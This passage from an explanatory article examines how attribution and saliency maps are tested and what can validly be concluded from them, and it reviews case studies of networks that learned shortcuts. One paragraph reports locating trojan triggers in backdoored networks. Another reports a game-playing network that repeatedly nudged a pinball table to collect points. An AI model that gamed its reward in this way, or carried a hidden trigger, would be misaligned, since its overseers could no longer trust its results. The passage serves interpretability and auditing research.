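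Song and colleagues then blurred the maps from several attribution methods before running the tests. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the network. It still improved the result in 76 of 81 comparisons under ROAR and 78 of 81 under ROAD, though many of the differences were small. Among unblurred maps, smoothness accounted for 82 to 95 per cent of the variation in ROAR accuracy between methods. This may help explain why Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad do well. Grad-CAM's maps are coarse and smooth, and Hooker and colleagues had noticed that the other two methods seemed to remove whole objects.

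### Planting the answer

Researchers who build the data themselves can know which part of the input determines the label. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli did this in 2021 with images made of two blocks, either of which could be on top. One block held a handwritten digit that determined the label, and the other held an uninformative pattern. The gradients of ordinary networks highlighted both blocks. When the digit was always in the same position, the gradients highlighted only the digit.

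This probably happens because the network has to detect a digit in either block, so it needs weights for both. Its output is then sensitive to the uninformative block, since drawing a digit there could change the class. The gradient measures this sensitivity correctly but doesn't show which block determined the output for this picture. Networks trained to resist small adversarial changes didn't have this problem, so the result depends on the network as well as the method.

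Also in 2021, Bastings and colleagues planted cue words in texts so that the cue determined the label. They checked that the trained networks followed the cue, then tested whether each attribution method ranked it near the top. They tested gradients, gradient times input, integrated gradients and LIME on BERT and on an older recurrent network. Some popular versions of these methods did poorly even with the simplest cues, and the best method varied with the task and the network. The researchers recommended repeating the test for each new combination of task and network.

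In 2023 Casper and colleagues tested maps on networks with trojans, hidden rules that make a network give a chosen answer whenever a trigger appears in the picture. They compared maps from 16 methods in a standard software library with the true position of the trigger, measuring the average difference per pixel. Most methods usually beat an edge detector, but only one, occlusion as Zeiler and Fergus described it in 2013, consistently beat a blank map.

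A blank map is hard to beat on average error. Suppose the trigger covers 4 per cent of the picture and should score 1, while everything else should score 0. A blank map has an average error of 0.04. A map that gives the trigger a score of 1 but has values of about 0.1 everywhere else has an error of 0.096, although anyone looking at it would see the trigger at once. The test also suits occlusion, because the picture has only one compact trigger, with no second copy that could maintain the network's output when the first is covered. The result is good evidence that a simple method can be the best choice for finding a small patch, but weaker evidence that the other 15 methods are useless.

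### Recent evaluations

A map can score well on each of these tests for reasons other than faithfulness. In *Saliency Maps Give a False Sense of Explanability to Image Classifiers*, Zhang, Figueroa and Hermanns (2025) conclude from experiments across methods and metrics that existing evaluations don't compare maps fairly, because each has its own implicit assumptions. They add that the maps don't explain a network's accuracy, how its classes are related or what happens when someone modifies an image. The criticism about modified images is the most serious, because accuracy and relations between classes are properties of a whole network, which a map of one output can't explain.

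Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Robustness* that tests of stability have a similar weakness. These tests add small amounts of noise to a picture and count any change in the map against the method. In one of the paper's examples, noise of at most 0.05 per pixel caused the network to misclassify about half the noisy copies. A map meant to explain the network's output should change when the output does. They propose comparing maps only for inputs that give nearly the same logit for the predicted class.

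For language models, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, propose judging attributions only on changes the model was trained to handle. They set two conditions for faithfulness. Agreement requires the scores to predict the measured effect of a change to within a stated tolerance. Validity requires the change to be of a kind that the model met in training. An ordinary language model never sees a text with a word blanked out, so its response to one is guesswork. Their own model, Steerling-8B, learns by filling in randomly masked tokens, which makes a missing token a familiar input. The score of token i is

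αᵢ = logit with the full text − logit with token i masked

This method is occlusion with a replacement that the model has been trained to handle, which removes the main objection to deletion tests. Like other forms of occlusion, it can still miss a fact that the text states twice. By definition, the scores match the effect of masking one token, so a demanding test would have to mask several at once. The method can't be applied directly to most existing models because they haven't had this training.

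Another way to avoid strange inputs is to edit the text and look inside the model. Xie and Al-Moubayed, whose comparison of attribution scores with interventions in GPT-2 Small found weak agreement, also made 100 pairs of sentences by deleting the one emotional word from a sentence or adding an emotional clause to a neutral one. They then measured how well attribution scores identified the internal features whose activity had changed, using the probability that a changed feature scores higher than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is chance. SHAP scored 0.792 for additions but only 0.520 for deletions. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. The correct answers in this test were only partly known, because the model's preference between "wonderful" and "awful" moved in the expected direction for 77 per cent of deletions and 70 per cent of additions.

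They also found that the choice of candidate features can reverse a comparison. They compared SHAP scores for single sentences with scores averaged over many sentences, using a small network that takes GPT-2's internal features as input. They ranked features by the size of their scores and checked the rankings against the measured effect of switching each feature off. Across all the candidate features, the average rank correlation was 0.345 for single-sentence scores and −0.223 for averaged scores. Among features that were active in the sentence, it was 0.077 for single-sentence scores and 0.371 for averaged scores. Switching off an inactive feature does nothing, so most of the single-sentence scores' advantage came from separating active from inactive features, which is easy.

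### Choosing a test

A sensible choice starts from the claim that someone wants to make about the map or the method:

| Claim | Suitable test | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| This network's output depends on these pixels | Deletion, compared with removing other regions of the same size and shape | The network responds to the strangeness of the altered picture |
| These pixels contain information about the label that the others lack | ROAR | The shape of the removed area reveals the class |
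| This method can find this kind of feature in this network | A planted feature, after checking that the network uses it | Real features may be fainter, larger or repeated |
| These scores predict the effect of a change | Making the change, including changes to several inputs at once | Easy cases dominate the average |

Trying more than one replacement value also helps in deletion tests. If replacing a region with grey changes the network's output but replacing it with a blurred copy does not, the change may be due more to the grey patch than to the loss of what it covered.

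Unlike these tests, many evaluations compare the map with a person's opinion of where the evidence lies, for example by checking whether the brightest pixel falls inside a box that someone drew around the object. Petsiuk and colleagues report such scores for RISE but warn against reading them as evidence about causes. If a network recognises cars partly by the road beneath them, a faithful map highlights the road and scores lower as a result. Agreement with annotations therefore measures plausibility. It is evidence of faithfulness only if another test, such as one with a planted feature, has already shown that the network relies on the region people marked.

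## Working out what an attribution allows one to conclude

Readers can draw false conclusions from a map even if its scores are computed exactly and it passes every test of faithfulness. Each method measures one property of a function, but readers usually want to know something else, and papers seldom make the difference clear. A survey in *Position* used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024, and found that only 11 per cent formally defined what their explanations were supposed to achieve.

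### "Raising this feature would raise the output"

The functions f(x) = x and g(x) = 3x − 2x² both equal 0 at the baseline 0 and 1 at the input 1, so every complete method gives the input a score of 1 in both cases. Raising the input from 1 to 1.1 raises f to 1.1 but lowers g to 0.88. The score is right for both functions because it measures how much higher the output is at the input than at the baseline, but it doesn't show whether raising the input further would raise or lower the output.

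Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, prove that this problem is general. Their theorem concerns someone who sees only the scores and has to choose between two claims about the model near the input, such as "raising this feature raises the output" and "raising it lowers the output". It has three assumptions:

- The method is complete, relative to one baseline or to an average over many.
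- The method is linear, so the scores for a sum of functions are the sums of their scores.
- The class of possible models is rich enough that a model's behaviour near the input doesn't restrict its behaviour further away. Neural networks easily satisfy this.

Integrated gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear, so by Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, no rule for reading their scores can guarantee better results than guessing. Someone who ignores the scores and says "raises" 70 per cent of the time will be right with probability 0.7 about any model that rises and 0.3 about any model that falls. These two probabilities add up to 1, as they do for every way of guessing. For any rule based on the scores, the worst-case probabilities of being right can't add up to more than 1 either.

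The reason is easiest to see in a model that is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature. Integrated gradients and SHAP then give each feature the value of its function at the input minus the value at the baseline. We can change that function near the baseline to produce any score, without changing it near the input. So for every model whose output rises as a feature increases near the input, there is another whose output falls but which has the same scores. A rule that outputs "raises" with probability q given those scores is right with probability q for the first model and 1 − q for the second.

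The theorem shows that inferring a model's behaviour from attribution scores can fail even when the method meets both of the theorem's requirements on it, as integrated gradients does. Sarpong and Commey's summary, that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, is therefore not quite right. The result is also a worst case over all models in the class, so it leaves open whether scores are informative about the networks that people actually train.

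The theorem doesn't apply when the model is known to be linear or when the change is infinitesimal. In a linear model, dividing a feature's score by its distance from the baseline gives its weight, which determines the effect of any change. For infinitesimal changes, the plain gradient is the right tool. The gradient of g at 1 is −1, which correctly shows that a slight increase lowers the output. But the gradient can mislead about larger changes. At 0.5 the gradient is 1, and raising the input to 0.6 raises g from 1 to 1.08, but raising it to 1.1 lowers g to 0.88.

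Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model to answer it. To find out whether a 10 per cent increase in one feature would raise the output, one can make the increase and check. By Hoeffding's inequality, 185 trials are enough to estimate how often random changes of a certain size raise the output, to within 10 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence, regardless of the number of features. This advice is convincing for someone with a specific question. But someone who has no idea what a network relies on can't try every combination of pixels, and an attribution may still help them decide where to look first.

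Correct advice about how to change an input can differ between nearly identical inputs. Suppose the output is x², the goal is an output of at least 1, and x can move by at most 1. From x = 0.1, moving up to 1.1 works but moving down to −0.9 doesn't, while from x = −0.1 only moving down works. A score whose sign showed which way to move would have to switch sign between these two inputs, so requiring scores to change smoothly conflicts with requiring them to give good advice.

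### "This feature is related to the label"

Suppose age and a disease both raise blood pressure, and the disease is equally common at every age. Let z be 1 for a patient with the disease and −1 for one without it, and let d be 1 for an old patient and −1 for a young one. The model receives blood pressure, x1 = z + d, and age, x2 = d, and has to predict y = z. The perfect model is x1 − x2, with weights (1, −1). *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) discusses the same example with one sign changed, and also mentions blood pressure and age as a realistic case.

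If all four kinds of patient are equally common, the scores for blood pressure and age are:

| Patient | Inputs (x1, x2) | Output | Integrated gradients from (0, 0), or SHAP with independent replacement | SHAP with conditional replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased, old | 2, 1 | 1 | 2, −1 | 1, 0 |
| Diseased, young | 0, −1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Healthy, old | 0, 1 | −1 | 0, −1 | −0.5, −0.5 |
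| Healthy, young | −2, −1 | −1 | −2, 1 | −1, 0 |

For the young patient with the disease, integrated gradients gives age the entire score, although age alone predicts the disease no better than a coin toss. Conditional replacement reduces age's scores but doesn't remove them.

Age is a suppressor variable. It is unrelated to the label, but it improves the prediction by letting the model remove irrelevant variation from another feature. The uninformative features in the artificial data that Hooker and colleagues used to validate ROAR had the same role. Deletion and retraining don't expose a suppressor, because removing it makes predictions worse. A new model that uses only blood pressure can classify at most 75 per cent of these patients correctly, compared with 100 per cent for a model that uses both features.

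The problem persists when the data are noisy. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, only one of two features is informative about the class, but both contain correlated noise. If the noise has variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the best linear classifier gives the uninformative feature a slightly larger absolute weight than the informative one. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023), Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues derived the scores mathematically for a problem of this kind and found that most of the methods they studied give the uninformative feature a non-zero score. It is less clear how often this matters in practice. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) describes the effect as hard to estimate and likely to differ between fields.

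These scores correctly describe the function x1 − x2, which does depend on x2, but it is a mistake to read them as facts about the disease. Even the statement that the model "uses age" can mean two things. If someone changes only the age in the patient's record, the output changes. If the patient actually gets older, blood pressure rises too, the two effects cancel, and the output stays the same. Haufe and colleagues apply this to a hiring model that puts a non-zero weight on a protected attribute, such as sex. The weight alone doesn't show whether the model is using that attribute to predict performance or removing the attribute's influence from another feature.

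They recommend methods designed for the question about labels. The Pattern method, for linear models, relates each feature separately to the model's output. In the example, the covariance with the output is 1 for blood pressure and 0 for age, so Pattern gives no credit to age, the suppressor. Later versions extend it to nonlinear models. But Pattern would be the wrong method for the leaf network because, like conditional replacement, it would give credit to the brown spots, which are correlated with the output although the network ignores them.

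Attributions on images may depend on something even simpler. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs after adding a translucent watermark to some of the pictures. The watermark was on 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats in one version of the training data, on half of each in another, and on none in a third. Networks trained on the first version clearly relied on the watermark. The probability that they ranked a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer indicated the class.

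Clark and colleagues then measured how much of the attribution fell on the watermarked area, using five methods that included integrated gradients and two relevance rules. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained more than 45 per cent of the variation in this measure, while whether the watermark had indicated the class in training explained at most 3 per cent. A bright watermark on a map is therefore poor evidence that a network has learned to associate it with a class. The scores might still be partly faithful, because a watermark can affect a network that never saw one in training. Networks trained without watermarks did somewhat worse on watermarked pictures, which suggests this happened here.

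Scores from one model also can't settle which of two correlated features matters more in general. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete (ordering every pair of features). If two equally accurate greenhouse networks rely on different thermometers, a faithful ranking has to differ between them, but a stable ranking has to be the same for both. One way to avoid the conflict is to give up completeness, by averaging over many models and declaring the thermometers tied.

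### "A feature with a score of zero is irrelevant"

Saturation and duplicate features can cause gradients and occlusion to give a score of zero to a feature the model uses. A Shapley value can also be zero for such a feature, even though it averages the feature's effect over every set of other features.

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, use a definition of relevance from logic. Take a set of features whose current values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the others have, and suppose that no smaller part of the set would do. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a small function where Shapley values disagree with this definition:

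| x1 | x2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

The input to explain is (1, 1). Fixing x1 at 1 guarantees an output of 1, so x1 is relevant and x2 is not. To get the Shapley values, we average the output over the unknown features, treating all four rows as equally likely. The average is 0.75 if neither feature is known, 1 if only x1 is known, 1.25 if only x2 is known, and 1 if both are. The scores are

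x1: ½(1 − 0.75) + ½(1 − 1.25) = 0

x2: ½(1.25 − 0.75) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.25

The relevant feature scores zero because learning its value raises the expected output by 0.25 in one order and lowers it by 0.25 in the other. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for every even number of features from four upwards, some functions with yes-or-no inputs and outputs have both faults at once. Létoffé and colleagues construct a continuous function with the same problem, which answers the objection that yes-or-no functions change too abruptly to be realistic.

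Létoffé and colleagues' remedy keeps Shapley's formula but changes the quantity it divides among the features. A set of features gets the value 1 if it guarantees the prediction and 0 if it doesn't. In the example, x1 then scores 1 and x2 scores 0. They compared this version with the standard SHAP software on 11 datasets, measuring the overlap between the top five features on a scale from 0 to 1. The average overlap ranged from 0.84 on a small dataset of iris flowers to 0.00 on MNIST. They see essentially no correlation in these results, which is too strong a claim for the smaller datasets. They also think researchers should reassess the most significant conclusions drawn from SHAP.

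The counterexamples show that a feature with a score of zero isn't necessarily irrelevant, but they don't show that Shapley values are wrong. The scores correctly divide the 0.25 by which the output exceeds its average, and x2 does affect the output whenever x1 is 0. Explaining why the output is above average requires different numbers from explaining what guarantees it. The counterexamples also don't show how common misleading zeros are.

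The logical definition requires a guarantee over all possible inputs, which nobody can check in a reasonable time for complex models, so the revised software checks it on a sample. In MNIST, the exact values of a few grey pixels in one image may not occur together in any other image in the sample. Those pixels would then pass the check, although they guarantee nothing about new images.

### "The gradient shows how the classifier tells the classes apart"

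Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Srinivas and Fleuret pointed out in 2021 that this number can be different for every picture, so we can add any function h(x) to all the logits and the classifier will still give the same probabilities for every input. But the gradient of each logit changes by the gradient of h, which can be anything we like.

Suppose the leaf network has a logit of 4m − 1 for diseased leaves and 1 − 4m for healthy ones, where m is 1 if the picture contains the mark and 0 if it doesn't. Now add 10s to both logits, where s measures how brown the spots are. The gradient of the "diseased" logit is still 4 for the mark, but rises from 0 to 10 for the spots. A map of that gradient would now mostly show the spots, which would satisfy a plant pathologist, but the network still makes every decision by the mark because adding the same amount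 to both logits doesn't change which is larger.

The usual training loss doesn't distinguish the two networks, because it depends only on the probabilities. Weight decay might favour the one without the extra term, but a trained network could still have one. Integrated gradients has the same weakness when applied to a single logit. Going from a baseline without spots (s = 0) to a picture with s = 1, the extra term adds 10 to both the score of the spots and the logit, so the scores still add up to the change in the logit.

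The solution is to explain a quantity that the shift doesn't change. The difference between the two logits is 8m − 2 for both networks, so its gradient is 8 for the mark and 0 for the spots. The gradient of a probability works too, and so does subtracting each feature's average score across all classes, as Shrikumar and colleagues recommend. Simonyan and colleagues avoided probabilities because these also depend on the scores of other classes, but that dependence is useful for explaining how a classifier chooses between classes. The problem doesn't arise in a network with a single output for a yes-or-no question, because it has no second logit to shift.

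### "The map shows how the network computes its answer"

Here are two networks that compute the larger of two inputs:

A = x1 + ReLU(x2 − x1)

B = x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2)

They give the same output for every pair of numbers. At (3, 1) both give 3, but the hidden unit in A is inactive, while the one in B has the value 2. Setting the hidden unit to zero leaves A's output at 3 and reduces B's to 1. The mechanisms are therefore different, but most attributions are the same:

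| Method, with 0 as the baseline | Scores in A | Scores in B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Occlusion | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |
| Shapley values | 2.5, 0.5 | 2.5, 0.5 |
| Relevance propagation, positive terms only | 3, 0 | 2, 1 |

Occlusion, LIME and SHAP use only the model's outputs, so they can't distinguish networks whose outputs always agree. Gradients and integrated gradients can't either, because a function's slope doesn't depend on how a network computes the function. Sundararajan and colleagues required attribution methods to have this property, which they called implementation invariance. The requirement is sensible for explaining a function, but it means that attributions can't show which mechanism a network uses to compute it.

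Relevance propagation does give different scores here, because it follows the connections inside each network. But one can't tell from the scores 2 and 1 that B subtracts one input from the other. The scores also depend on the choice of rule, since the basic rule gives (3, 0) for both networks. Finding the mechanism requires examining and changing the hidden units, as researchers did for modular addition.

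For many purposes this limit is harmless. If two networks agree on every possible input, users will get the same answers from both. But the mechanism matters when someone removes units, trains the network further or reuses part of it.

### What does follow, and from which method

The following conclusions are sound if the computation is accurate:

- **A very small increase in this feature alone would raise this output.** This follows from a positive gradient. To apply it to the choice between two classes, the output should be the difference between their logits.
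- **Replacing this region with this filling changes the output by this amount.** Occlusion measures it directly. The result doesn't carry over to other fillings, or to removing several regions at once.
- **These features account for the whole difference between this input and this baseline.** This follows from any complete method if the two inputs differ only in those features, as with a photograph and a copy without the mark. How the method splits the total among the features depends on the method.
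- **The function depends on this feature somewhere.** A non-zero score from integrated gradients is enough, and so is one from SHAP with independent replacement, provided that the score is larger than the numerical or sampling error. SHAP with conditional replacement doesn't support this conclusion, and a score of zero doesn't support the opposite one.
- **These values guarantee the prediction.** Logical methods can prove this for models that are small or simple enough. For larger ones, a check on a sample supports the claim only for that sample.
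- **This feature is related to the label.** This requires data in which someone has compared the feature with the label. A high attribution score is at most a reason to make the comparison.
- **The network computes its answer in this way.** This requires interventions on the hidden units, like setting the hidden unit to zero in A and B.

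## Looking for shortcuts with attribution maps

An attribution map can be useful without proving anything if it leads someone to notice a suspicious feature and test it. Several research teams have found real shortcuts this way. Results from controlled experiments have been less encouraging, especially when participants weren't told what to look for.

### The horse and the source tag

Researchers often call reliance on a shortcut the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) found a case that also involves horses when they examined two classifiers for PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs with 20 classes. One was a deep network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that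 summarises the statistics of small patches across a picture and passes the summary to a simpler classifier. Both did very well on the test set for classes such as horse, car and train.

Relevance propagation gave very different maps for the two classifiers. On some horse pictures, the deep network's map highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher-vector map mostly highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a tag naming the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. Nobody had noticed the tags, since people rarely look through thousands of photographs one by one.

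The researchers then edited the pictures. When they cut out the tag, the Fisher-vector classifier could no longer recognise the horse, but the deep network's output hardly changed. When they pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher-vector classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse". The edits are much stronger evidence than the map, but the researchers would have had no reason to try them without it.

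### Grouping many maps

Looking through maps by hand is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues partly automated it with a method called spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy:

1. Compute a relevance map for every picture of a class.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size.
3. Measure how similar each pair of maps is, and sort the maps into groups by spectral clustering.
4. Show a person the groups that stand out.

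Spectral clustering finds the number of groups from the eigenvalues of a matrix. In a simple version, each map's diagonal entry is its total similarity to the other maps, and each off-diagonal entry is minus the similarity between two maps. Suppose two maps are bright on a horse and two are bright in a corner, with a similarity of 1 within each pair and 0.1 across pairs. The eigenvalues are 0, 0.4, 2.2 and 2.2, and the large jump after the second eigenvalue, from 0.4 to 2.2, indicates two groups.

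For the horse pictures, SpRAy found four groups of maps. One highlighted the horse and rider, another highlighted hurdles and other riding scenery, and two highlighted the source tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones. The tag probably formed two groups because SpRAy compares maps position by position, and the tag's position depends on the shape of the picture. A shortcut whose position varied between pictures might not form a group. The photographer's mark on the fruit growers' pictures would not form a separate group, because it is in every picture of a diseased leaf, but an average of all the maps would reveal it.

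SpRAy also exposed a shortcut in the deep network. The network accepts only square pictures, so the researchers had padded the borders of pictures that weren't square. The padding around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. The researchers had inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand and missed this. They then changed the padding method, which strongly affected the network's output.

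In another case, the clue was that a network's maps stopped highlighting the flippers as it learned to play a pinball video game. The researchers watched the games and saw that the network moved the ball to a high-scoring switch, then nudged the table so that the ball crossed the switch repeatedly. A real pinball machine would end the game after a few strong nudges.

### Pneumonia detectors at other hospitals

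Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, exposed a shortcut mainly by testing networks on X-rays from other institutions. They trained networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), from Mount Sinai Hospital, or from both, and kept X-rays from Indiana University for an outside test. They measured the AUC, the probability that a network ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it, which is 0.5 for guessing.

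| Training data | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | – | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | – | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on X-rays from both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on their combined test set, but only 0.733 and 0.805 on the two hospitals separately. The combined score was higher because pneumonia was much more common in the X-rays from Mount Sinai (34.2 per cent) than in those from NIH (1.2 per cent). In the combined set, an X-ray with pneumonia almost always came from Mount Sinai, and one without it usually came from NIH. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861. A network could easily do this, because another network that Zech and colleagues trained to identify the hospital was right for more than 99.9 per cent of NIH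 and Mount Sinai X-rays.

To check that the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, they drew training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall rate at 5 per cent. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network did about as well in Indiana as on new X-rays from its own hospitals. When one hospital had about ten times the rate of the other, the network did better on new X-rays from the same two hospitals, but not on those from Indiana. This experiment is convincing because only the rates changed. The Indiana scores are uncertain, since that set contained just 39 cases of pneumonia, and the 95 per cent interval around 0.815 runs from 0.745 to 0.885.

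Zech and colleagues also made maps, but for the network that identified the hospital. Their evidence about pneumonia came from the outside data and the controlled training sets.

### COVID-19 detectors

Early in the pandemic, many researchers trained COVID-19 detectors on positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the disease perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such detectors and investigated them with several methods in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. In their first dataset, the positive X-rays came mostly from figures in scientific papers and the negative ones from a single US hospital.

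| Kind of evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Outside test data | The detectors lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain |
| Saliency maps | The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often the letters that mark left and right, arrows, the image edges and the outline of the heart |
| Generated X-rays | Networks trained to make negative X-rays look positive, and the reverse, altered the lungs but also added or removed letters and changed the borders |
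| Edited X-rays | Swapping the letters between a positive and a negative X-ray changed the output more than swapping random patches of the same size |

The outside data revealed a problem but not its cause. DeGrave and colleagues first checked explanations other than shortcuts. Simpler networks did no better on the outside data, so excess capacity wasn't the problem. The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some positive patients might have had no visible signs in their lungs. But counting only the positive patients whose X-rays a radiologist had marked as showing COVID-19 didn't close the gap.

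The researchers then used the maps to choose features to test by editing the X-rays. Besides swapping the letters, they moved the collarbone region to the top edge of an X-ray, which raised the predicted odds of COVID-19. The patient's position differed between the two sources but has no medical connection with the disease.

DeGrave and colleagues also found that passing a test on outside data doesn't rule out a shortcut. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam about as well in the outside data as in their own. If more men than women had COVID-19 in both datasets, a detector could rely on sex in both without becoming less accurate. The difference in patients' positions also appeared in both datasets. They conclude that only a minority of the detectors' performance came from real signs of the disease. They call for the use of explanation methods before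 any clinical use, and their own work supports this, provided that someone then tests what the maps suggest.

### Models trained without labels

Many classifiers now build on a model that someone else trained without labels for the task. A shortcut in that model can affect every classifier built on it. In a 2024 preprint, *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues looked for such shortcuts in the representation, the list of numbers that a model computes for each picture.

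BiLRP is a method for explaining why a model treats two pictures as similar. The model represents each picture as a list of numbers, and the similarity is calculated by multiplying each number for one picture by the matching number for the other, then adding up the products. BiLRP applies relevance propagation to each number and then multiplies the scores for the two pictures. Suppose the representation is a single number, which is 3 for each of two X-rays, with 2 coming from printed text and 1 from the lungs. The similarity is 3 × 3 = 9. Pairing text with text contributes 2 × 2 = 4, pairing lungs with lungs contributes 1, and the two pairings of text with lungs contribute the other 4.

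Kauffmann and colleagues applied BiLRP to PubMedCLIP, a model trained to match medical images with their captions, and found that it represented X-rays of COVID-19 patients as similar largely because they contained similar printed text. A classifier built on this model had 88.6 per cent accuracy, averaged over patients with and without the disease. It wrongly reported COVID-19 in 40 per cent (about 10 of 25) of the negative X-rays from the collection that also supplied the positives, but in none of the 45 from NIH. The numbers are small, but the pattern is consistent with the classifier using features of the source.

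The original CLIP, which learned from pictures and captions on the internet, also relied on text inside the pictures. It treated two pictures of garbage trucks as similar because of a logo in the corner. When the researchers put a logo on every test picture, the accuracy of a truck classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0 to 80.5 per cent. They then removed the early-layer feature maps that responded most to text, and accuracy on the pictures with logos returned to 85.0 per cent.

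Different training methods led to different shortcuts. SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which learn to give two altered crops of the same picture similar representations, ignored the logo. But the similarities they found between pictures of fish came from the people in them, probably because a person in the centre appears in most crops. On pictures that all contained people, the accuracy of a fish classifier built on Barlow Twins fell from 83.1 to 75.6 per cent, while that of a network trained with labels from the start fell from 86.2 to 84.2 per cent.

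Some shortcuts have no particular location. Kauffmann and colleagues tested a detector that finds manufacturing defects by measuring how much a picture differs, pixel by pixel, from the most similar defect-free examples. Ordinary maps mostly highlighted the real defects, with some relevance scattered over the background. They then divided the relevance by spatial frequency, which separates broad shapes from fine detail, and found that the scattered part came mostly from very fine detail. When they switched to a better method of shrinking the pictures, which smooths out this detail, the share of defects the detector missed rose from 4 to 26 per cent. Blurring the detector's input avoided nearly all of this decline in performance.

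They describe their work as the first to show that such effects are widespread in learning without labels. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already found them in every anomaly detector it studied, but it didn't cover models that learn representations.

### Comparing maps with radiologists' outlines

In all these cases, experts looked for problems and reported the ones they found, so we can't tell how often maps fail to reveal a problem. X-rays allow one kind of systematic comparison, because radiologists can outline the diseased area. The Decoder's *Clinical AI*, a news report, describes a 2022 study by Saporta, Rajpurkar and colleagues that compared seven saliency methods with human experts on ten conditions in chest X-rays. Every method located the disease less accurately than the radiologists did. The researchers concluded that the maps are not yet reliable enough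 to validate a single clinical decision.

They suspect that the maps' low resolution is part of the problem. Each map has 14 by 14 cells, and a typical X-ray is about 2,000 pixels wide, so each cell covers a square about 143 pixels across.

This study gives doctors a good reason not to use a map as an outline of the disease. It is less useful for judging whether maps can reveal shortcuts, because agreement with people's outlines measures how plausible a map looks to people.

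Two studies from 2026 report better results in the clinic, but neither tested whether doctors could find a shortcut. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read 912 scans, first without Grad-CAM maps and then with them. With the maps, their accuracy rose from 96.7 to 99.9 per cent, or from about 30 errors to about one, and they read about 25 per cent faster. But by the second reading, they had already seen every scan. A fairer trial would randomise the order or give a comparison group a second reading without maps.

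For *PulmoX-Net*, clinicians reviewed 100 Grad-CAM maps of chest X-rays that the network had classified correctly. They judged that 93 per cent of the maps focused at least partly on the lungs or chest, but in 9 per cent they saw signs that the network was responding to image artefacts. Because every classification was correct, measuring accuracy would not have identified those nine. They are reasonable candidates for further tests, though the maps don't establish that the network would fail without the artefacts.

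### Shortcuts that nobody has named in advance

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested the fruit growers' situation. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis in knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. To create a shortcut, they added a small hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training pictures of a single class.

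Adebayo and colleagues then verified that each network had learned the shortcut by adding the feature to pictures that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted a network as relying on the shortcut if more than 85 per cent of these pictures switched to the shortcut's class, and as normal if fewer than 10 per cent switched for each of the features. Earlier researchers who planted features had mostly tested whether a map highlights a feature they already knew about. Adebayo and colleagues also compared maps of pictures that didn't contain the feature.

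The table gives the structural similarity of the maps for the hospital tag in the bone-age task, where 1 means identical maps. The "ideal map" highlights only the tag.

| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut network on tagged pictures, and the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network on tagged pictures, and the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
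| Both networks on tagged pictures | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Both networks on untagged pictures | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

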